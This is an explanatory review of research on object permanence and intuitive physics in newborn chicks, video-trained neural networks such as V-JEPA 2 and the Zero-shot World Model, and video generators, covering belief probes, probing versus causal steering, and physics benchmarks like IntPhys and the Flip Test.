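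Chicks seem to be ahead of human newborns in perceiving partly hidden objects. Regolin and Vallortigara (1995), in *Perception of partly occluded objects by young chicks*, found that chicks could recognise the object they had grown up with when part of it was covered. A chick has to follow its mother soon after hatching, while a baby is carried for months, so their visual systems need not be equally mature at birth. Versace and Vallortigara acknowledge that the evidence for object permanence in infants a few months old is compatible with early learning, unlearned knowledge and knowledge that matures after birth.

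### Training networks on what a chick sees

In *Are vision transformers more data hungry than newborn visual systems?* (2023), Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood gave neural networks the same rearing as chicks. They built virtual copies of the chicks' chambers with a video-game engine, recorded the view of an agent moving around inside them, and trained the networks on the images. The networks were transformers, a general-purpose design not made specifically for vision. They learned without labels, using the fact that images close together in time usually show the same thing.

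Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise an object from new angles in a world that contained only that object. This is good evidence that networks don't always need far more visual experience than a newborn animal. But the task was recognition, so the result doesn't show that a network trained this way would look for the object behind a screen. The learning method also has a built-in bias towards continuity, because it treats neighbouring moments as belonging together.

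A network is more likely to be learning in a similar way to a chick if it fails on the same things as well as succeeding on the same things. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* reports that chicks could recognise virtual objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. A later paper, *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, uses line drawings to argue that transformers and chicks share some limits.

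### Networks trained on children's video

A child's surroundings are far more varied than a chick's chamber. SAYCam, a collection of head-camera recordings, has 472 hours of video from three children aged 6 to 32 months. Each child wore a camera for about two hours a week. At ten waking hours a day, the video amounts to about 47 days of experience.

Su and colleagues trained a V-JEPA network on SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys 2. It scored 50%, the same as guessing. A V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%, and a network trained on SAYCam to predict pixels scored 53%. V-JEPA 2 scored 52% after training on more than 3,600 times as much video as SAYCam contains. Su and colleagues suggest that networks may also need the kind of information children have about their own movements and actions, which video doesn't provide.

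The results do not test that suggestion. All four scores are within the range expected from guessing, so they don't show whether children's video is a better or worse source of physical knowledge than online video. The study also can't show whether being able to act would have helped, because none of its networks could act. Su and colleagues note that SAYCam captures only a small part of what a child sees.

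Aw and colleagues got much better results from children's video by changing the learning method and the test. Their Zero-shot World Model learned from 868 hours of video from BabyView, a collection that then covered 34 children. "Zero-shot" means the model does each task without any training on that task.

The network receives two frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. It gets all of the first frame but only a tenth of the second, about 102 of 1,024 patches, chosen at random. It then predicts the rest of the second frame, and training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels. The visible patches are too few to show what things look like, so the network has to get that from the first frame, but it can use the patches to work out how the objects and the camera have moved. In a check on 100 online clips, revealing only ten patches led to 65% less error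 in the parts that stayed hidden.

Aw and colleagues get answers from the trained network by making a small change to its input and measuring how its prediction changes. To find the outline of a mug on a table, for example, they use three steps:

1. Perturb: they take a patch from the mug and place it 25 to 35 pixels away in the second frame. They also reveal the corners of the picture in their original positions, so that the network doesn't treat the change as a movement of the camera.
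2. Compare: the network predicts the rest of the second frame. If it has learned that a mug moves as a whole, the prediction shows the entire mug in its new position. A program measures how far each part of the picture has moved.
3. Aggregate: the program marks the parts that moved far enough as belonging to the mug. It repeats the process in eight directions and combines the results.

The program measures movement in a similar way. It adds a white dot to one point in the first frame and finds where the dot appears in the predicted second frame. The same procedure can show which of two points is farther away when it is given pictures from two cameras side by side, because nearer points shift more between the pictures.

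### What the Zero-shot World Model learned

SpelkeBench tests whether a network can outline whole physical objects in 547 images, without having to name the objects. The score is the area inside both the network's outline and the correct one, divided by the area inside either. If each outline encloses 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 80/120, or 0.67.

Aw and colleagues separately tested physical interactions with 100 pairs of frames. In each pair, a hand moves an object, pulls away its support, pushes it into another object or moves it without affecting a separate one. The network receives the first frame, the hand's new position and a few patches from the border. It passes if its prediction is closer to the real second frame than to the first.

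For comparison, they tested V-JEPA 2, ResNet-50 (which learns from labelled photographs) and DINOv3 (which learns from still images by matching different views of the same picture). The table gives scores for the larger Zero-shot World Model. The outline columns show results with images 256 and 512 pixels wide.

| Network | Training | Outlines, 256 | Outlines, 512 | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
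| Zero-shot World Model | children's video | 0.50 | not tested | 95% |
| Zero-shot World Model | 7,000 hours of varied video | 0.61 | not tested | 100% |
| DINOv3 | standard images | 0.48 | 0.57 | not tested |
| DINOv3 | children's video | 0.48 | 0.52 | not tested |
| V-JEPA 2, large | standard video | 0.25 | 0.31 | 96% |
| V-JEPA 2, large | children's video | 0.37 | 0.38 | 37% |
| ResNet-50 | labelled photographs | 0.40 | not tested | not tested |

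The Zero-shot World Model's lead over DINOv3 on outlines is small, and DINOv3 does better with larger images. It isn't obvious which comparison is fairer, because the larger images contain four times as many pixels but let DINOv3 divide the picture as finely as the Zero-shot World Model does. DINOv3 also learned a good deal about outlines from the same children's video, so the two-frame method is not the only way to learn about them.

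The difference on physical interactions is much larger. With children's video, V-JEPA 2 fell from 96% to 37%, while the Zero-shot World Model still scored 95%. The researchers had to score V-JEPA 2 differently because it predicts features rather than pixels, but that doesn't explain its drop. They could not run this test on ResNet-50 and DINOv3, which process single images.

The test is easier to pass than the high scores suggest, because the measure covers the whole picture. A prediction that showed the hand in its new place could be closer to the second frame even if it got the object wrong. A stricter measure covered only the object the hand was moving, and counted a prediction as right if the object's motion was reasonably accurate. The Zero-shot World Model was right in 91% of cases. It was right 98% of the time when an object had to move as a whole, but only about 84% when the outcome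 depended on support.

A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks. So did one trained on that child's recordings only once, in order of age, with clips shuffled only within each day. The model can therefore learn from a narrow range of surroundings, without repeated training on the same footage.

None of this concerns hidden objects. Aw and colleagues considered testing object permanence but decided that a failure would be hard to interpret, because it could result from poor memory rather than poor physical understanding.

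Video from children's head cameras is also less useful for some other kinds of learning. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) used a later version of BabyView, with 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. Networks learned to match words with objects, but they did far better when their image-processing part had first trained on internet pictures. Their progress during training also differed substantially from children's.

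### What has to be there from the start

Aw and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the view that much of what infants know about objects is inborn. Their network had only its architecture and learning method built in, and it learned how objects move by training on video much like what a child sees.

However, the built-in procedures for getting answers contain assumptions of their own. The one for outlines treats whatever moves together as a single object, which is very close to Spelke's principle of cohesion. The network has to learn which parts of a mug move together, but its designers supplied the rule that parts moving together form an object. When they instead grouped patches with similar features, the larger children's-video model's score on outlines fell from 0.50 to 0.41. Aw and colleagues reply that every method needs some instructions for doing a task, and that genes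 could specify instructions this short. A defender of core knowledge could accept this and say that the instructions are the core knowledge.

The order in which the model learned is a more direct problem for Spelke's argument that a child must be able to pick out objects before learning how they behave. The model made 80% of its eventual improvement on physical interactions after about 9% of training, but took about 70% of training to get that far in outlining objects. The tests differ in difficulty, and Aw and colleagues warn against reading the order as a real sequence of development. A network could also use information about objects before it can outline them accurately. Still, the model did not need to outline objects well before it could predict what a push would do.

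The chick experiments pose a different problem for accounts based on learning alone. In the world where objects always came back from behind the wrong screen, a network trained only to reduce its prediction error, with a long enough memory, should learn to expect them there, but the chicks did not. If this result holds in more than four birds and with harder tests, an ordinary predictive network would need something extra to match the chicks, such as a fixed rule or a period after which some of its weights stop changing.

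Wood and colleagues, like Spelke, think that spontaneous activity before birth could set up such a rule. They add that connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons fire in close succession, which favours patterns that continue over time. A critical period, after which learning slows or stops, could then keep later evidence from changing the rule. Wood and colleagues suggest training networks in the same two stages. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) addresses the first stage, but a network can develop a newborn's visual organisation without expecting hidden things to persist.

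The rearing experiments controlled what the chicks saw but not their brain activity before hatching, so it is still unclear whether their expectation comes from that activity.

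## Whether a video network keeps track of an object it cannot see

A network can pick out the impossible video in an IntPhys pair without keeping any information about the ball behind the screen, as the clue in the grain showed. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) therefore looked for that information directly. They hid an object from V-JEPA 2 and checked several times a second whether the network's prediction for the hidden region still contained the object.

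### Two worlds that differ only in the hidden region

Xie and Alanwar call their method a belief probe. It has five steps:

1. A program draws a ball moving at constant speed across a textured background, sometimes with other shapes moving above it. It makes two versions of the video. From a chosen moment, the ball carries on in one version and is gone in the other. The versions differ only in the strip along which the ball travels.
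2. From that moment on, the researchers withhold the strip from the network. Nothing in the picture covers the ball, but the network no longer receives those patches.
3. The encoder turns the visible patches into features, and the predictor guesses the features of the missing strip.
4. The encoder also processes each complete version, which gives the features the strip would have with the ball and without it.
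5. Every 0.27 seconds, the program checks which version the guess is nearer to at the place where the ball should be.

The network's "belief" is the share of 60 scenes in which the guess is nearer to the version with the ball. It measures how often the ball wins the comparison, not how confident the network is. Xie and Alanwar also measure how clearly it wins:

*e* = (distance to "gone" − distance to "present") ÷ distance between the two versions

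If the guess is 5 units from "gone" and 4 from "present", and the two versions are 2 units apart, *e* is 0.5. *e* is positive when the guess is closer to "present", negative when it is closer to "gone", and zero when it is equally far from both.

Random guessing would give a belief of 50%, but a network with no memory could score far lower because it would fill the strip with background, which is closer to the version without the ball. In the main control, the researchers therefore hide the same strip in a video that never contained a ball. In another, the ball leaves the frame just as they start hiding the strip, which shows whether the network remembers where the ball is or only that there was one. They also calculate the score a program would get by copying the last visible features into the gap.

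### How quickly V-JEPA 2 loses the ball

The table shows belief according to how long ago the ball was last visible. The control and copying rows use the huge version of V-JEPA 2.

| Ball | Network | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving | large | 58% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| moving | huge | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| moving | giant | 98% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| moving | control, no ball drawn | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
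| moving | copy of the last view | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% |
| stationary | large | 95% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
| stationary | huge | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| stationary | giant | 100% | 12% | 27% | 3% |
| stationary | control, no ball drawn | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| stationary | copy of the last view | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% |

All three versions lose track of a hidden moving ball within about 0.3 seconds. From 0.53 seconds on, the huge version keeps track of a stationary ball in an average of 41% of scenes, the large version in 16% and the giant version in 13%. Copying the last view would keep the stationary ball in 97 to 98% of scenes. When Xie and Alanwar tested the huge version on IntPhys, it got 80% of the object-permanence pairs right, so a model can score well on that test and still lose track of a hidden ball almost at once.

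A weak trace of the ball remains in the prediction. For the huge version of the network and a moving ball, *e* fell from 0.014 to −0.030 in the first 0.27 seconds, which took belief from 92% to zero. But in the control without a ball, *e* was −0.094, and the gap between the two lasted for the whole 3.5 seconds. The trace is too weak to keep the prediction nearer to the version with the ball than to the version without it. Whether this counts as object permanence depends on what one wants from the network, since a robot that acted on the nearer version would act as if the ball had gone.

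The test could be unfair to V-JEPA 2, which was trained on clips with about 90% of the picture missing and the same blocks hidden throughout. Xie and Alanwar therefore hid a block in every frame and let the ball roll into it after 2.1 seconds in view. Belief still fell to about half or less within 0.3 seconds, and to 30% or less after that. When they also hid a random 90% of the surroundings, results for the large and giant versions changed little, but the huge version now kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, with belief between 87% and 100%.

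The predictor may fill a gap from whatever surrounds it at the same instant, and use the past only when those surroundings provide little information. In another test, which fits this explanation, the researchers showed the ball again at the end of the clip, and belief rose only in the last hidden step before it reappeared, from 0% to 15%. A system that predicted continuous motion would have used both ends of the path to fill in the middle.

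Training with hidden blocks can, however, produce a network that keeps track of some hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar trained the large version for another 16,000 steps on real video, again hiding blocks for the whole clip. It then kept track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, but still lost stationary ones. When they added masks that hide a region only from some moment onwards, the network kept track of stationary balls but tended to leave moving ones where they were last visible. V-JEPA's general method of predicting features therefore doesn't prevent it from keeping track of hidden objects, but the experiments don't identify which part of the original training caused the failure.

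### What the encoder has and the predictor leaves out

In a harder version of the test, an opaque box closes over the ball and then either stays put or moves with the ball inside. The researchers trained a probe on the encoder's features for the closed, moving box. The probe detected whether a ball was inside with 91 to 100% accuracy for the full 3.5 seconds. The encoder processes all the frames of a clip together, so it does not have to carry information about the ball from one moment to the next. The predictor works from the same clip, but it did not predict a ball in the box when the box opened. Its belief measure was 5% after half a second and 2% after one second.

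The encoder and predictor were tested in different ways, which might explain the gap between their results. To check, Xie and Alanwar trained a probe to detect the ball in the encoder's features and applied it to the predictor's output. The probe found a ball in the opened box in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later. A new probe trained on the predictor's output could tell almost perfectly whether the video had earlier shown a ball going into the box. The output therefore reflects whether a ball went into the box, but it lacks the features that the encoder produces for a visible ball.

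The encoder loses the information in videos of real hands too. When the researchers added a coin to videos of an open palm, a probe on the hand's features detected it with 75 to 89% accuracy. Once the hand had closed, accuracy was 56 to 59%, not much better than guessing.

Two networks that learn in other ways also had trouble. VideoMAE, which fills in missing pixels, kept track of the largest ball for about 0.3 seconds and smaller ones hardly at all. Nvidia's Cosmos predicts the next chunk of a video from the earlier ones and gives each possible continuation a probability. Xie and Alanwar measured how much more probable Cosmos made a ball than an empty space when the box opened, then subtracted the same measure for videos in which the ball had left the frame. When the box had stayed put, the difference favoured the ball in 97% of 30 scenes after about one second and in 87% after two. When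 the box had moved, the figures were 53% and 23%.

Without that last control, Cosmos would have appeared to keep track of the ball in the moving box, because it favoured the ball in at least 90% of scenes when compared with videos that never contained one. It seems to have predicted a ball somewhere, but not inside the box. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) reports a related failure in 23 video models. When the camera turns away from an event and then returns, the models tend to resume the event where it left off, as if no time had passed.

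### Teaching the predictor about containers

Xie and Alanwar next trained the predictor of the huge version of V-JEPA 2 for 3,000 steps on computer-drawn scenes in which a ball goes into a box that later opens, leaving the encoder unchanged. At a delay of half a second, this training raised belief that the ball was in a moving box from 5% to 100%, and belief stayed at 100% for delays of up to 2.9 seconds. In controls with no ball in the box, it stayed at zero. The same program made the training and test scenes, which makes success easier, but belief was still 85 to 97% with photographic backgrounds behind the box.

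The network's IntPhys score also rose, from 84.2% to 93.3%. To test whether it did better because it had learned that hidden things persist, Xie and Alanwar trained three other sets of predictors without the container exercise. The first set learned from similar scenes with moving objects, the second from scenes where nothing moved, and the third from scenes where every object jumped to a random place in every frame, so no object had a continuous path.

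| Extra training | IntPhys | Belief, moving ball after 1.07 s | Belief, ball in a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.2% | 3% | 0–17% |
| containers | 93.3% | not reported | 100% |
| moving objects, no container exercise | 94.3% | 88% | 0–30% |
| nothing moves | 93.8% | 18% | 0–30% |
| objects jump at random | 88.7% | 58% | 0–30% |

Two of the three sets of predictors trained without the container exercise gained at least as much on IntPhys as the container-trained predictor, although none of the three learned to keep track of a ball in a box. Predictors trained on motionless scenes scored almost as well on IntPhys as those trained on moving ones, but were far worse at keeping track of a moving ball. Even training on scenes with jumping objects produced nearly half of the largest gain, probably because it helped a network trained on real video adapt to computer graphics. Xie and Alanwar used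 IntPhys without the later repair to its grain, so sensitivity to the joins in its videos could also have contributed.

The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. When the researchers took the lowest surprise over several context lengths, scores were 90.6% for motionless scenes and 91.0% for jumping objects, so the five-point difference between them shrank to 0.4 points. Container training brought no clear gain on IntPhys 2. Scores across six context lengths ranged from 52.8 to 54.0% before the training and from 51.2 to 54.2% after it.

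Xie and Alanwar also trained another version, including its encoder, on videos of real hands closing over coins. On eight new events, it correctly distinguished a hand that still held a coin from one whose coin had been taken away beforehand and one that had never held a coin, but its IntPhys score fell to about 30%, well below chance. So a rise or fall in IntPhys score is not by itself evidence that a network has gained or lost object permanence. To support either claim, researchers need to compare the network with others that had similar extra training without the relevant events, and to test separately whether it keeps track of the hidden object.

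The belief probe also has weaknesses. All three sets of predictors trained without the container exercise kept a stationary ball in at least 88% of scenes, even the predictors trained on objects that never stayed in one place. They may have learned to copy the last view or adapted to the style of the drawings. The container-trained predictor's belief in the ball was also too persistent, remaining at 65% or more for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap even when the end of the clip showed that the ball was gone from its path. The predictor seems to fill in a ball by default more than it uses the evidence. Xie and Alanwar have not yet run the two-version test on real videos of objects going out of sight.

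### Giving the network a memory

Designers can add memory to a video network instead of changing its training videos. *HERA* (2026) describes an adapter that supplies V-JEPA 2's predictor with selected features from earlier in the video. The adapter raised the score on IntPhys 2 from 52.6% to 54.4%, or about nine more correct pairs out of 506. This small gain suggests that short memory is not the main obstacle, although the adapter may not have retrieved the right features.

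Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026), in *iSEE*, had more success with a network that divides the scene into object slots. An ordinary slot network updates every slot in every frame, so when an object disappears, its slot starts to represent whatever is now visible. When a slot's share of the picture drops well below its earlier peak, iSEE freezes the slot's record of the object's appearance, while a separate component keeps updating the object's position. That component learns from where objects reappear, without any labels. In computer-generated videos from a fixed camera, objects returned to their own slots after 86% of disappearances, compared with 32% for the network that iSEE builds on. But iSEE's designers built in the assumptions that a hidden object keeps its appearance and follows a continuous path, so its success doesn't show that a general video network would discover them.

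### What a probe can read from different networks

A probe can read from the encoder that the ball is in the box, even though the network's own prediction is wrong. Punzo and colleagues looked for such information in networks trained in three ways: the V-JEPA family, the VideoMAE family and LTX-Video, which generates video by removing noise. They trained three kinds of probe to label videos as possible or impossible. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the features averaged over the clip. A multilayer probe applies a small neural network to the same average. An attentive probe receives the features of every patch at every moment and can learn which to combine.

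The tests used IntPhys 2 and an adapted version of Minimal Video Pairs, a collection by Benno Krojer and colleagues. On IntPhys 2, the probes were scored by the strictest rule for sets of four videos, under which guessing gives 17%. On Minimal Video Pairs, a probe had to label both videos in a pair correctly, for which guessing gives 25%. The table shows results for the largest version of each network, at the layer where the probe did best.

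| Network | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, multilayer | IntPhys 2, attentive | Pairs, linear | Pairs, multilayer | Pairs, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48% | 46% | 65% | 48% | 88% | 95% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 39% | 54% | 66% | 48% | 86% | 94% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 37% | 40% | 59% | 43% | 72% | 93% |
| VideoMAE | 31% | 35% | 74% | 36% | 65% | 92% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51% | 48% | 59% | 36% | 66% | 90% |
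| LTX-Video | 50% | 45% | 48% | 50% | 69% | 83% |

No training method scored highest on both tests, and larger networks did not consistently do better. The choice of probe mattered more. VideoMAE had the lowest score on IntPhys 2 with a linear probe and the highest with an attentive one. The IntPhys 2 test had only 51 sets of videos, and V-JEPA 2's attentive score varied by about 12 points between training runs, so small differences in IntPhys 2 scores mean little.

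These scores are far higher than the same networks achieve through surprise. About 97% of the adapted pairs came from InfLevel and GRASP, where using the original V-JEPA's surprise to identify the impossible video worked only 62% and 66% of the time. But the probes had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled videos of the same kinds, and could have learned regularities in them that have little to do with physics.

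To check their results, Punzo and colleagues trained attentive probes on shuffled labels. The scores fell to about chance or below, so the probes' power alone does not explain their success. The probes could still have used a clue that merely accompanies the correct labels, since shuffling the labels would break that link too. Punzo and colleagues also shuffled the frames of the test videos. Scores on the pairs fell sharply, as they should if the probes relied on the course of events. On IntPhys 2, however, the linear and attentive scores for V-JEPA 2.1 did not change at all, so those two probes did not rely on the order of events.

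### Why readable information may go unused

A probe is an added component, so it may succeed by extracting information that the network's own later layers never use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that how well a probe can read information from part of a network does not establish whether that part affects the network's answer. The paper tested networks that count the objects in a picture. These networks answer from a single summary position, which collects information from the rest of the picture layer by layer. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the patches that contained objects, but changing those patches did not affect the answer, apparently because no more information passed from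 them to the summary position. In the middle layers, the probe could barely read the count from the object patches, yet changing them changed the answer.

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) tried this with VideoMAE. Alam trained a linear probe at the sixth of the network's 12 layers to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys videos, and it was 70% accurate. Adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the features raised the average estimated probability that a video was impossible from about 0.6 to 1, and subtracting it lowered the average to 0.

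Alam concludes that physical reasoning in VideoMAE can be steered. But the rating came from the same probe that supplied the weights, and the result follows from arithmetic. Suppose a probe has two weights, 3 and 4, and computes:

score = 3*f*₁ + 4*f*₂

Adding 0.6 to the first feature and 0.8 to the second, a step in the direction of the weights, raises the score by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 for every video. This would happen even if the rest of the network ignored both features. Alam also made the change in earlier layers, and the probe's rating still shifted, so the change carries forward through the network. But the experiments don't show an effect on anything VideoMAE itself produces, such as its reconstruction of the hidden pixels.

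In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph and colleagues suppressed the connections between nearby moments about a third of the way through V-JEPA 2, where probes first become good at telling possible from impossible videos. A probe's accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78% to 52%, while accuracy at classifying photographs fell only from 34% to 30%. This is good evidence that the network builds the information that distinguishes possible from impossible videos there. In another experiment, changing one probe direction hardly altered the direction of motion that probes read from the features, which stayed more than 80 degrees from the target. Changing dozens of directions together brought it to within half a degree. An experiment that changes only one direction may therefore fail because it changes too little of what the network uses.

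The clearest evidence that networks use the information in their features comes from video generators. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read which way a ball was rolling from the features of three generators. They then took starting points that would produce a ball rolling left and pushed the features towards "right" during the early steps of generation. This turned some of the balls around in all three generators, while pushing towards "left" never made a ball roll right. Asking for a rightward ball in the text prompt worked less often than changing the features, at 30% for one generator and under 5% for the others. They could not steer other quantities this way, and the ball was in view throughout. Nobody has yet shown in these networks that changing a record of a hidden object changes what appears when the object is uncovered.

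## What video generators know about physics and what they show

Shifting a video generator's features towards "right" can make a ball roll right instead of left, so information inside these networks can affect the videos they produce, though it may not normally do so. A generator's features might clearly differ between physically possible and impossible events while its videos still break physical rules. In 2026, researchers tested both the features and the videos, and the results for the two were very different.

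### From noise to video

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which learn to make video by removing noise. A compressor converts each clip into a much smaller set of numbers and can convert such a set back into a clip. A second network, usually a transformer, works only with the compressed form. During training, a program mixes random noise into a compressed real clip, and in many recent generators the transformer learns to predict the direction from the noise to the clip.

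To make a new video, the program starts with pure noise and repeats one small step many times:

next state = current state + step size × predicted direction

Suppose one of the numbers starts at −0.4 and its predicted direction is always 1.2. Four steps of 0.25 take it to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In a real generator, the transformer makes a new prediction at every step, using all the other numbers and the user's text prompt or first frame. It usually works on the whole clip at once, so it doesn't calculate an event from start to finish as a physics engine does.

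Video generators are trained to produce videos that resemble real footage, and a video can do that while getting the physics wrong. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi et al., 2026) gives the example of a generated block sliding down a ramp, which looked fine by itself. When a video showed two blocks of different mass on identical ramps, they reached the bottom at different times. They should have arrived together, because mass makes no difference if the slope and friction are the same.

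The researchers tested eight kinds of motion by comparing two objects in the same video, which avoids having to know the true scale or speed of the scene. For most of them, they calculated:

score = 1 − |*a* − *b*| ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are two measurements that should be equal. If one block takes one second and the other three, the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Six generators scored about 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality, but none scored above 0.42 on physics, even though the researchers excluded videos with grossly wrong motion. But these are tests of textbook mechanics, and many adults would also expect the heavier block to arrive first, so the low scores don't show that generators lack the expectations infants have.

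One early explanation was that generators copy their training examples. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained small generators on simple videos of moving balls. For balls moving at a constant speed within the training range, the average error in speed was 0.012, close to the 0.010 due to the measuring method itself. For speeds and sizes outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither more videos nor larger networks reliably reduced it. A generator trained on fast balls moving in both directions could make a slow ball turn round, apparently because the nearest training example moved the other way. More variety did help in a separate test with new combinations of familiar objects, where the share of visibly wrong videos fell from 67% to 10% as the training set grew to cover more combinations.

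### Running a generator backwards

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, looked inside generators instead of judging their videos. They wanted to know whether a generator's features differ between possible and impossible events. But a generator normally starts from noise, so it has no features for a real test video. The researchers obtained them by starting from the compressed test video and reversing the steps:

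earlier state = later state − step size × predicted direction

An exact reversal would need the direction predicted at the earlier state, which isn't known yet. They used the direction at the later state instead and took 100 small steps to limit the error. Running the generator forwards from the recovered noise reproduced the original video with only minor flaws.

They then trained linear probes on each of the transformer's blocks (groups of layers) to label single videos as possible or impossible. Across IntPhys and InfLevel, probes on the generator WAN-1.3B were right 81.3% of the time, compared with 71.4% for probes on the large version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on two other generators, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, also did better on average than those on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE.

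Probes trained on the compressed videos scored 50%, the same as guessing. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the transformer constructs the physical information itself, but the compressed videos must already contain whatever distinguishes possible from impossible events, because the transformer has no other source of information about the video. The transformer makes that information readable by a linear probe.

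The probes could also predict a ball's starting position and speed from the generators' features for videos in Kang and colleagues' collection. The fit was nearly perfect for position in all three generators and for speed in two. If the generators that Kang and colleagues trained also encode speed this well, a lack of information about speed probably didn't cause their failures on unfamiliar speeds.

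The 81.3% figure may partly reflect the flaw in the grain of IntPhys's videos, which Esmati and colleagues don't report checking for. The generators also did well on InfLevel, which doesn't have that flaw. But on IntPhys 2, every network's score fell to between roughly 55% and 68%, and the generators were no longer ahead overall.

The result also depends on the number of steps. With 20 steps instead of 100, the probes' accuracy for WAN-1.3B fell from 82% to 57%, although the reproduced video still looked much like the original. Esmati and colleagues think the physical information belongs to the exact path from noise to video, which large steps don't follow closely. If so, a generator that takes only a few steps may never form features that a probe can use to recover this information.

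To find which blocks affect the output, researchers added noise to one block at a time while WAN-1.3B was generating a video, then used their probes to rate the result's plausibility. Adding noise to blocks 3 to 5 produced the lowest ratings, but the probes detected plausibility best around block 22 of 30. Noise in an early block affects all the later ones, so the low ratings don't show that the early blocks contain the physical information.

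### Why another study ranked a generator last

Punzo and colleagues' results agree with those of Esmati and colleagues for linear probes, the only kind that Esmati and colleagues used. The generator LTX-Video was at or near the top with linear probes, but it came last on both of Punzo and colleagues' tests with attentive probes. V-JEPA and VideoMAE seem to contain more information that only a stronger probe can extract.

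The scoring also makes the gap between the studies look larger. In one run on IntPhys 2, LTX-Video with an attentive probe labelled 64% of single videos correctly, which is within Esmati and colleagues' range, but got only 43% of the sets of four videos right by the strictest rule. The studies also tested different generators. Punzo and colleagues did not test WAN-1.3B, and their main comparison used a version of LTX-Video with 13 billion weights, while Esmati and colleagues used one with two billion.

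A probe may also be detecting something simpler than physics. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, used four image networks that were not trained on video and process each frame separately. They treated the features of successive frames as points along a path and measured how unevenly the path moved or turned. In each pair of videos, they marked the one with the less even path as impossible. The four networks combined got 93.3% of IntPhys 2 pairs right, and each network alone also beat V-JEPA 2.

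Internò and colleagues call the link "purely statistical" and don't claim that these networks represent physics. They also compared one network's measure with recordings of people's brain activity. While objects were hidden, the brain signal that reflects how many objects a person is remembering stayed high, but the network's measure fell almost to zero. A network can therefore do very well on IntPhys 2 without keeping track of hidden objects. The probes on generators might be detecting similar sudden changes in the features.

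### The Flip Test

In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) judged video generators only by how they continue a starting picture. In one task, a 20 cm cube sits near the edge of a desk. The cube stays if its centre is 2.9 cm inside the edge and falls if its centre is 2.9 cm past it. The two starting pictures are otherwise identical, so a generator should produce opposite outcomes from them.

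The first part of the test has 300 such pairs, half simulated and half realistic. Of the 300 realistic pictures, 59 came from filmed events, and the rest were edited photographs or synthetic images. The tasks include showing whether a ball fits through a gap and which way a seesaw tips. For each video, the generator received one picture and a prompt that named both possible outcomes without indicating which was right. Two multimodal language models then classified the outcome in each video. A pair counted as solved only if both models classified both videos as showing the correct outcome.

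The best of the 11 generators, Google DeepMind's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% of pairs, less than the 25% expected from random guessing. It solved 31.3% of the realistic pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones. Larger and newer models did little better than others, and extra training on physics or reasoning barely helped.

A generator can score below chance without having anything backwards. Suppose it ignores the cube's position and makes the cube fall in a proportion *q* of its videos. To solve a pair, it must show the cube falling in one video and staying in the other, in the right order. The chance of that is:

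*q* × (1 − *q*)

This is 25% if the cube falls half the time, 9% if it falls 90% of the time, and zero if it always falls. A generator that strongly favors one outcome therefore does worse than a coin toss. The table, which adds up Luo and colleagues' results for each model, shows that this is mostly what happened.

| Result for a pair | Best model, simulated | Best model, realistic | All 11, simulated | All 11, realistic |
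|---|---|---|---|---|
| both outcomes right | 8 | 47 | 60 | 307 |
| same outcome in both videos | 100 | 86 | 857 | 912 |
| different outcomes, but wrong | 4 | 4 | 42 | 55 |
| a video unclear, or judges disagreed | 38 | 13 | 691 | 376 |

The last row suggests that strict judging may have caused the low scores. One judge matched human labels for only 79% of a sample of 600 videos. But leaving out every unclear or disputed pair would raise the overall score only to 6% for simulated pairs and 24% for realistic ones.

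The realistic pictures had some influence on the generated videos. When the videos for a realistic pair showed different outcomes, they were right in 307 of 362 cases, compared with 60 of 102 for simulated pairs. Luo and colleagues suggest that photographs contain familiar clues, such as a ring that is clearly wider than its post. None of the 11 models solved any of the 15 simulated cube pairs.

### Control steps and sweeps

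A generator could solve some pairs just by reacting to any change in the picture. The second part of the test checks for this with groups of four pictures. In the cube task, the cube might overhang the desk by 38%, 46%, 54% and 62% of its width. The steps are equal, but the outcome should change only at the middle one, which crosses the tipping point at 50%.

None of the 11 generators reliably did this. For each one, the outcome changed about as often on the decisive step as on the other steps. The two rates differed by at most seven percentage points, which could have been chance. When Gemini 3.6 Flash, a multimodal language model, answered in words from the same pictures, its answer changed on 61% of the decisive steps and 15% of the others. Misreading some videos would shrink any such difference for the generators, but is unlikely to have hidden one this large in all of them.

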